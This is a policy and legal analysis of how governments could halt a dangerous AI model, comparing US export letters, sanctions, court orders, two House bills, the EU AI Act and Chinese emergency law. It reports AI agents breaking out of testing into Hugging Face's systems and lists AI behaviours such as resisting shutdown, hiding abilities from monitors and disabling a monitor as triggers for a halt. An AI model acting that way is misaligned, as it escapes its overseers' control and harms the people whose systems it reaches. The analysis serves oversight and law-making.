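The Commerce Department halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein explains that the requirement takes effect at once because the department can send such a letter without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. The letter also did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control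 bureau, told a House committee (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It set no end date and no conditions for lifting the restriction. The Commerce Department could change the order as easily as it had issued it, and did so in letters of 26 and 30 June. The department kept the right to reconsider, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

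Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly before, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

The letter cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with how Commerce used them. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It is a poor fit for a restriction on Canadians and Germans, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential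 to national security. It fits better but covers only exports.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets text back but never sees the weights, which stay on the servers of the developer or its cloud provider. Export law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". If answering a prompt does not count as a release, the June letter could lawfully stop foreign employees from handling the weights but not foreign customers from using the model.

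The existing rules mostly favour that narrower reading. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with ordinary software. The rule on exports to foreigners inside the country covers source code, which programmers write and can read. It excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

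Commerce has two replies. The first is that access may eventually give away much of what a model can do, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. But this resembles the laborious reconstruction that the rules already ignore for object code. The second, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. This is a stronger legal argument, but it supports a control on those answers, not on every conversation with a foreigner. It would justify a total ban only if the developer's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

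In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House presumably thought existing law did not cover such use.

A developer would still struggle to challenge a similar letter quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over the June letter on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Kessler has since told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". He is probably right that the threat works, at least against a company that also needs the government's goodwill, but a shutdown authority should not depend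 on developers choosing not to challenge it in court.

The bigger weakness is that the letter barred only foreigners, who are the wrong people to target in many AI emergencies. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but a developer that could would have been free to keep serving Americans. If a model were attacking its own operators, barring foreigners would do almost nothing to stop it and would remove some of the engineers who could.

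### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Lawyers can prepare the declaration and the order in advance, so both could take effect within hours.

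Sanctions authority suits a crisis caused by a foreign actor. If a hostile foreign group has stolen model weights or is renting American computers to run them, the Treasury can block the group's property and forbid companies to deal with it. Some sanctions on Russia already cover cloud services. The authority is much less suited to an American company's model misbehaving in an American laboratory, because the threat does not come from abroad.

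The courts have also limited what a president can do with the act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs. The ruling did not change the power to block transactions, but the Court warned against reading large new powers into the act's general words, and a power to shut down domestic AI models would be one. The act also bars controls on "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they stopped the government from restricting TikTok, and Legion LegalTech raised it against the June letter. The developer of any model that generates text could easily make the same argument.

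### Defence production and the courts

The Defense Production Act, better known for making companies produce things, lets the government put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules for the act, an allocation directive can also require a firm to stop making something or stop using particular facilities. In principle, the government could use such a directive to stop a training run at a data centre.

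The Defense Production Act would be risky to rely on. Officials have to connect the order to a defence programme, and nobody has tested whether stopping a dangerous model counts as one. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so an agency that includes them in its plan has to keep checking that they are still in force.

Under the federal rules, a judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before they could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days and can usually be extended once. It binds the defendant and anyone who knows of it and is actively helping the defendant, which could include a cloud provider. In February 2010, a federal judge granted Microsoft such an order, which cut off 277 internet domains used to control a network of hijacked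 computers before the operators knew about the case.

However, someone with a legal claim has to bring the case. A company could sue under the federal computer-crime statute if an AI agent had broken into its computers. In July 2026 Hugging Face would have had to sue unknown defendants, because it did not learn whose agents had broken in until the attack was over. It is harder to see who could sue over a training run that has not hurt anyone. A judge also has to learn the technology from affidavits overnight, and may prefer to wait for the developer's answer.

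### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early use. The order gives nobody the power to halt a model, since the framework is voluntary and, according to Transformer, the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

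The voluntary framework could still save time in a crisis. Officials who have tested a model for a month know what it can do and whom to call, and they may persuade a developer to delay a launch. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. But the framework is least useful against a developer that does not want to take part, as Representative Ami Bera pointed out at Kessler's hearing. Kessler answered that the bureau could restrict models whose developers ignored the framework, which makes the export letter the penalty for not taking part.

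### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safety measures if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU. These are formally requests, but a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

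The normal procedure takes weeks. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Act also applies a rule from EU product law that gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities act against it.

Neither step has to delay an urgent case. The dialogue is optional, and the rule on responses has an exception for urgency, provided that the company gets its hearing as soon as possible afterwards and the authorities promptly review the measure. So the Commission could lawfully request a withdrawal on the first day, but it might not manage it in practice. It normally decides as a body of 27 commissioners, and although it can empower one of them to take some decisions, it would have to arrange that before the crisis.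 A fine also requires a separate procedure, so a provider that ignored the request on Monday would not be fined that week.

Article 93 applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run or most tests of an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

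### China's emergency rules

China can act through its general emergency law because its national emergency plan covers AI security incidents. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, gives the government leading a response different powers for different kinds of emergency. After an accident, that government can restrict equipment use, close premises and suspend business activities that could spread the harm. In a public security incident, it can control equipment and electricity supply in a particular area. Officials could use either set of powers to stop a data centre, including any training under way there. The law requires measures to be proportionate to the danger, but officials do not need a court's permission first.

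Separate rules from 2023 govern generative AI services offered to the public in China, but not research or internal use. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. For foreign services, the rules mostly let the authorities block access from inside China.

On paper, the Chinese powers let the government intervene more deeply in a laboratory than any powers now in force in the United States or the EU. Their likely weak point is the decision to use them. Responsibility moves from local to national government as the severity of an emergency increases, but a strange pattern in a company's logs does not show how severe the emergency is. Local officials may spend the first day working out which level of government is responsible.

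### Two bills in Congress

Neither of the main American bills had passed by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber.

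The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter AI laws, but the new text had not been published. Senate negotiators have been drafting a rival bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three House members released another outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The details below may therefore change, but the two July texts show most of the choices a legislature faces.

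### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If staff have an 80% chance of reaching each of these four people within an hour, and nobody can stand in for them, the chance of reaching all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

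An order is possible only after the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
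- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm, so the Secretary can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. An agent that quietly disabled its monitor would qualify, for example. But the bill does not let the Secretary act early against dangers that come from people. A jailbreak that could help criminals attack a power grid is not a covered incident until the attack has done its damage, and neither is the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service. On 12 June 2026 the Secretary could not have used this power against Fable 5, regardless of what Amazon had found.

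#### Would it cover a new model?

The power applies only to a company that made at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model is exempt because it earned nothing the year before. On that reading, Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, could not be covered until 1 January 2027, 206 days later. Developers now replace their leading models so often that some would be obsolete before the law covered them.

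A court might instead read the phrase to mean all of the company's large AI systems together, which would cover every major developer. The bill supports either reading. The Secretary would have to update the definitions by regulation within 90 days and then every year, and could settle the question in those regulations. Congress could settle it more simply by writing "from any covered technology".

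#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The bill probably would not cover the OpenAI incident, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet. But OpenAI would have a good answer, because the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing".

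The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could fix this by covering any system that affects computers outside the test, whether or not the company offers it to others. They wrote the bill for a different kind of accident. The draft is timestamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the break-in, although Broadband Breakfast treats the break-in as the reason for the bill.

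#### Appeals, penalties and the missing end date

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer in that time, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that used its full 48 hours might still be waiting on day seven. It could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

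The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no conditions for lifting it and no duty to review it. A halt could outlast the danger because nobody in the department had a reason to reconsider it.

The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, but only after notice and a hearing, so in the first week the department's main recourse would be to have the Attorney General ask a district court for an order. The law also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose stop control failed during a crisis could therefore take four weeks to repair it without breaking the law.

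### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The other bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would give the power to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult only a new Under Secretary for AI Security and would not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before any incident has occurred. This part of the bill has no exception for testing.

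"Imminent" means present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

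Conduct like that of OpenAI's agents fits this list, so the dispute would be about the scale of the damage. On 5 July 2026, when responders knew only that agents had taken over an internal server, a claim of $1 billion in damage would have been hard to support. It was easier to argue a week later, when agents were inside another company's systems.

The bill leaves unclear whether help with a weapon is "publicly available" when other companies' AI models offer it. The June jailbreak would have raised this question, because Anthropic maintained that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Anthropic would have cited the clause that counts help only if it is "not publicly available". The government would have cited a separate exclusion for information people can already find, which applies only if they can get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Congress should settle the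 question, because it will come up whenever several companies sell similar models.

#### How the two orders work

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone, before any technical assessment exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there is no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and send the explanation with the order. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.

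| Days after the developer receives the order | What the bill requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 after the Secretary issues it | Congressional committees have a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
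| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in force, and only after deciding on any hearing the developer has asked for. In the case in the table, that leaves five days. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the bill allows another provisional order only if the facts are materially different. Delay therefore disadvantages the government, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it disadvantages the developer.

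Every order must describe the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also describe how. The Secretary must lift the order once the criteria are met and respond within 14 days to any request to lift it. The letter of 12 June 2026 included none of this, and Anthropic's staff had to find out in meetings what would satisfy the government.

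An order also covers versions of the named model made by modifying its weights, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and helps the developer continue, so a cloud provider that received a copy of the order would have to stop helping too. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If the Attorney General had to go to court, the judge would have to enforce the order without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

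#### Where it falls short

The Secretary must hand over all the evidence behind the order and prove that it is adequate, but not until the hearing, which could be up to 40 days away. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed, no court would decide whether it had been justified. The Secretary would not have to publish the provisional order. These rules make the order very hard to block in the first week and leave a lot of room for misuse.

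There is also a gap in its coverage of training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ useful calculations a second needs this long to get there:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

For those 11.6 days, a developer could argue that the Secretary had no frontier model to make an order about. But the bill treats a company that has only started such a run as a frontier developer, so the sponsors may have meant to cover the run from the beginning. The Secretary's authority is clearer over further training of an existing large model, because the calculations already used to train it count towards the total. Such further training would probably include the reinforcement learning during which OpenAI's agents left their first note in May.

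The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. The government could avoid this rule in a second letter like the one to Anthropic by giving a different reason, such as Chinese access, or no reason at all, and a court would then have to work out the real one. The rule could also conflict with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, because another law counts as an exception only if it refers expressly to section 8, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer facing an order from Homeland Security could argue that it came from the wrong department.

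### Orders that cross borders

A government can enforce a halt only where it can reach the developer, its staff, its computers or its customers. The June letter worked worldwide because Anthropic is an American company and chose to withdraw the models everywhere. If Anthropic received a request under Article 93, it could close the service in the EU and leave it running elsewhere. That would keep people in the EU from misusing the product, but it would not stop an agent running in a Texas data centre from attacking European computers.

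The US government would have to rely on indirect pressure against a dangerous model abroad. It can forbid American cloud companies to host the model and stop exports of chips to its developer, but neither measure stops machines the developer already owns. The two House bills do not solve this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad only so far as other laws permit. A FRONTIER order could legally bind a foreign affiliate, but an American court cannot send marshals into a data centre in another country to enforce it.

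The government of the developer's home country should normally issue the main order, and other governments should issue matching orders to data centres and cloud providers on their own territory. They can prepare by agreeing on a common form that identifies the model, its known copies and the hour by which each host must stop running them. Otherwise, officials in a second country may spend a day rewriting the order to fit their own law. If the home government will not act, the others can at least cut off access to the model and ask their own courts or regulators to stop any copies within their jurisdiction.

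### What a better statute would take from each bill

The FRONTIER Act provides for a better order, one that covers dangers that have not yet caused harm, applies to internal use, and expires unless renewed. But the AI Kill Switch Act would prepare companies better, by requiring them to maintain the means to stop their systems before any emergency.

A legislature that combined them should shorten the first period. Forty-five days is much longer than a five-day crisis, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to check the evidence again during the first week. A provisional order could instead last seven days. The developer would receive the evidence within 24 hours, and an independent official would decide by day seven whether the order continues. This official should be available at weekends. The law should also provide for stand-ins and duty officers, since the bill gives the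 power to the Secretary and does not mention delegates.

Until then, an American agency's best plan is to draft several legal documents in advance. An export letter would suit a danger from foreign users, and a sanctions order would suit a foreign group running stolen weights. For an AI agent attacking somebody's computers, the Justice Department should have court papers ready with blanks for the names. None of these clearly covers an internal training run, so the agency would have to ask the developer to stop it.

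### What each instrument could achieve in a week

The table assumes that officials have drafted the documents in advance and that the developer resists. The last two rows are bills, not law.

| Instrument | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 7 days | Who must sign | Does it reach a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Bars foreign nationals from the model | Still in force; a second letter can narrow it | Still in force, though a court may be hearing a challenge | Commerce Secretary signed in June 2026 | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the weights |
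| US emergency economic powers | Blocks a foreign group, if an existing emergency declaration covers it | Blocks it under a new declaration | Still in force, subject to challenge | The president, or the Treasury under an existing order | Only with a foreign interest in it |
| Defense Production Act | Probably nothing | Possibly a directive to stop using certain facilities | The same, with a serious risk of losing in court | Usually the Commerce Secretary, for a defence programme | Possibly, but untested |
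| US court order | Possible with sworn evidence of immediate harm | More likely, once the judge has heard both sides | Still in force; a first order lasts up to 14 days | A federal judge, after someone sues | Yes, but hard to get before any harm |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | A request | A request | A request | Nobody can order a halt under it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Lawful if urgent, but unlikely | Possible if urgent | Possible if urgent; otherwise at least 10 working days | European Commission | No, if the model is not yet on the market |
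| China's emergency law | Can stop a service or a data centre, once officials treat it as an emergency | The same | The same | The government leading the response | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order possible, but only after a covered incident | Still in force; the time to petition has ended | Still in force; an answer to any petition is due | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two others | Not for a new model |
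| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Provisional order on preliminary evidence | Still in force; Congress has a copy | Still in force; courts cannot yet review the evidence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting one official | Yes, clearly so once training passes 10²⁶ calculations |

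## Guarding against wrongful and politically motivated orders

The Commerce Department could halt Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because hardly anyone else had to agree. An opinion piece in Transformer called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. A shutdown authority has to be fast, but if its holders answer to nobody, they can use it against a company they dislike.

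Checks before an order delay the halt. In the earlier example of a danger that would do $20 billion of damage over five days, a two-day hearing would allow $8 billion of it. But a power without checks can also become slow, because developers who distrust it will resist. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within five hours while objecting in public, but a developer that expected unfair treatment might spend three days in court first. Officials need far less time than that to find a second signatory and write a page of reasons.

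The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that arbitrary-looking rules encourage companies to game them or comply selectively. Developers who fear punishment may also strip out abilities that network defenders rely on, security experts told Axios.

### What critics and officials said after June 2026

Most critics accepted that the government might sometimes need to stop a model. Rozenshtein found the letter's legal basis plausible, but objected that the letter set no standards and relied on disputed technical facts. He wants Congress to decide when the government may switch a model off, and by what process. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers' plans don't make clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted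 AI development paused, so an official might find public support for an order even if the evidence for it was weak.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes handling AI jailbreaks the way software companies already handle security flaws. Officials would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline to repair the safeguard, and escalate only if the repair failed. The developer would also get written notice, a chance to respond and an appeal. Because the model would stay online in the meantime, Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe. On 12 June the two sides would have argued about whether that exception applied, because they disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

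Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. A new agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours, then issue a temporary order and explain it in writing within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would check one claim against tests it had run before the model's release. That seems reasonable, but in a fast crisis the agency should issue the order first and review the claim while the model is off.

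Anthropic had asked for a government power to block dangerous models before such a power was used against it. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests several limits that lawmakers could combine. An agency might have to sue for any remedy, except that in an imminent catastrophe it could act provisionally, and a court would then have to uphold the action within a set period. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also be barred from relying on its own risk assessment and have to wait until the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk. This last limit would strongly favor developers. Under it, the agency could not have acted on Amazon's warning alone on 12 June, even if the warning had been right, because Amazon was neither the developer nor an independent evaluator.

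The administration defended its export controls on Anthropic by saying it had tried persuasion first. A White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort", an account Bracy repeats in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had answered within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

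The blogger thezvi, a sceptic of the government's case, expects in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that some company will one day insist that all is well and be badly wrong. That is a good argument for letting officials overrule a developer before a hearing. The order should still include reasons and an end date, because officials can supply both without delaying the halt.

### Whether the order was retaliation

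Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. Early in 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, according to the R Street Institute. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when the June letter arrived. Rozenshtein adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

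There is also evidence against retaliation. Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and let the launch go ahead, which would be odd if it were looking for an excuse to retaliate. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its newest models to vetted partners. None of this settles the question, because officials can have both a sound reason and a grudge.

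Just Security suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. The last disclosure is the best check on favouritism. Every order should list the comparable models that officials examined and explain why they left any of them running. A good reason might be that another developer's safeguards block the same method. If officials have no reason, a judge can see that without understanding much about AI.

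### Checks that work after the order

Officials should give the developer written reasons for the order within a day. This helps engineers repair the fault and prevents officials from changing their justification later. If the order cites a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, officials who want to continue the halt over Chinese access would have to issue a new order and defend it.

The government should also publish part of the order on the first day, including the model's name, the order's legal basis, its scope and its end date. Customers deciding whether to move to another supplier mostly need the end date. The government should keep the method of attack confidential until the developer has fixed the flaw, because others could copy the attack.

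Court review works better if the government has to start it. The first lawsuit over the June letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, not from Anthropic. A developer may not want to sue a government that regulates it and buys its products. Anthropic's proposal for provisional orders avoids this problem because an order would end unless a court upheld it, whether or not the developer challenged it.

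A short order can still end before any judge rules on it, as the June order did. Compensation would help here, because a claim for money gives a court a reason to decide the case afterwards. But paying for every false alarm would be a mistake. If officials halt models whenever there is a 5% chance of danger, 19 of every 20 halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. At $150 million for each three-day halt, the bill would be:

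19 × $150 million = $2.85 billion

That is worth paying to prevent $20 billion of damage once, but an agency that had to pay it from its own budget would soon stop issuing orders. The government should pay from general funds, and only when officials lacked the required evidence at the time they acted. Business customers should also be able to claim compensation. Legion, which had no part in the dispute, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser.

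### Why an expiry date is not enough

Presidents easily avoid the automatic expiry of emergency declarations under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it more than 40 times.

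The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, require particular findings or provide for court review. Congress could originally end an emergency by its own vote, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president has been able to veto a resolution to end one, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In early 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, the Senate by 59 to 41. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

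Shorter limits do not help much if the same official can renew the order. Under a separate law, the Energy Department can make a power plant keep running for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 it ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its retirement date, citing a shortage that summer. It renewed the order in August, a day before it expired, and again in November. Kranz puts the net cost of the first 90 days at $53 million. Opponents could ask the department to reconsider its orders, but by January 2026 it had refused every request.

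An AI halt would be just as easy to renew, and the official who ordered it would have a personal reason to do so, because ending it might look like admitting a mistake. A different person should therefore decide whether to extend it.

### A majority that has to grow

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter form of expiry in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism. A president could use emergency powers alone for a week or so, until the legislature could vote. A simple majority could then continue them for two or three months. Each two-month extension after that would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% to 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first declaration lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a simple majority, and later extensions need 60%.

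Under Ackerman's rule, supporters of an emergency need the votes to continue it, while under the National Emergencies Act opponents need the votes to end it. This difference can decide whether an emergency continues. Only 41 of 100 senators voted to keep the border emergency, so it would have ended that spring under Ackerman's rule, although some senators may have voted against it only because they knew the president would veto the result.

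David Cole, another legal scholar, replied that Ackerman trusted legislators too much and judges too little. Legislators often defer to a president when the public is frightened, and the first vote comes when people are most afraid. Requiring a rising majority also lets a minority end powers the country still needs. Ackerman accepted this risk because the legislature would by then have had months to pass an ordinary law.

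Congress cannot vote several times in a week, but a standing panel of seven people could apply the same idea to AI halts. Suppose the members decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary extension and a 30% chance of supporting a groundless one.

| Votes needed out of seven | Chance that a necessary extension passes | Chance that a groundless one passes |
|---|---|---|
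| 4 | 97% | 13% |
| 5 | 85% | 3% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.4% |

Requiring five votes instead of four removes most of the groundless extensions while ending a tolerable share of the halts that should continue. With a six-vote rule, the panel would end more than 40% of the halts that should continue, which is acceptable only if the government has another way to keep a dangerous model off, such as a court order. The members may also vote as a bloc. If one president had appointed four members who always agreed with him, a four-vote rule would provide no protection.

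### What a court could decide within days

A developer could argue that an order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The courts have not settled how far that protection extends to AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that it probably covers the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. An order to lock up weights would therefore be easier to defend than one that stops millions of people from using a model to write.

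The developer would call the second kind of order a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume a direct ban on publication to be unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but are more willing to accept a licensing scheme with fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that any restraint before a court ruling be brief, that the ruling come promptly, and that the government bring the case and bear the burden of proof. A seven-day order that the government must then justify in court fits these requirements much better than an order with no end date.

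Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away, is a smaller obstacle because the hearing can come after the order if the danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets inspectors stop a dangerous mine at once. The operator can then ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days.

Judges can move quickly when they have to. In June 1971 the government sued to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A trial judge ruled in four days, and the Supreme Court 11 days later. But the judges in that case could read the documents, and a judge cannot assess a disputed jailbreak in the same way.

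Within the first week, a court could realistically answer three questions:

- Did Congress authorise this kind of order? Legion argued that a decision of such economic importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, which a judge can consider without any technical evidence.
- Did the officials follow the required steps?
- Is the order broader than its own reasons? A judge could, for example, let foreign engineers back in to repair the fault.

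Retaliation would take longer to prove. The Constitution forbids officials to punish a company for its views, but a court would usually need the officials' messages and testimony to establish their motive. The law should therefore require officials to preserve their records from when they first discuss a halt.

### A timetable of checks

The scheme below is for suspending a public model. It puts one check before the order and the rest after it.

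| Time | What officials must do | If they do not | Delay to the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Two authorised people sign an order that names the model, the suspected danger, the scope and an end date seven days away | The developer need not obey | Usually under an hour |
| Day 1 | Give the developer the reasons and evidence, list the comparable models they checked, and publish the order without the dangerous details | The order lapses | None |
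| Day 3 | Obtain a report on the evidence from an independent evaluator with security clearance, and ask a court to uphold the order | The order lapses | None |
| Day 7 | Persuade an independent official to extend the order, for at most 14 days | The order lapses | None |

After day 21, the order should continue only if a court has upheld it and the panel of seven approves. Approval could require four votes for the first month and five for each later month.

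The second signature is the only check that delays the halt. The deadlines create a different risk, because a clerical failure could end a necessary halt. If officials have a 95% chance of meeting each of the three deadlines, they miss at least one about 14% of the time. The independent official could be allowed to grant a 12-hour grace period once for each deadline. If this prevented four out of five misses, only about 3% of necessary halts would end this way. The agency should also have separate staff to write the reasons, so that the people managing the crisis can keep working on it.

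Two officials loyal to the same president could still suspend a company's model on invented evidence, perhaps just before a rival's launch. If the company lost $50 million a day, a full week's suspension would cost it $350 million. If the evaluator had an 80% chance of exposing the order on day three, and the order ended then, the average loss would fall to $190 million. That is still a severe punishment, and compensation might take years.

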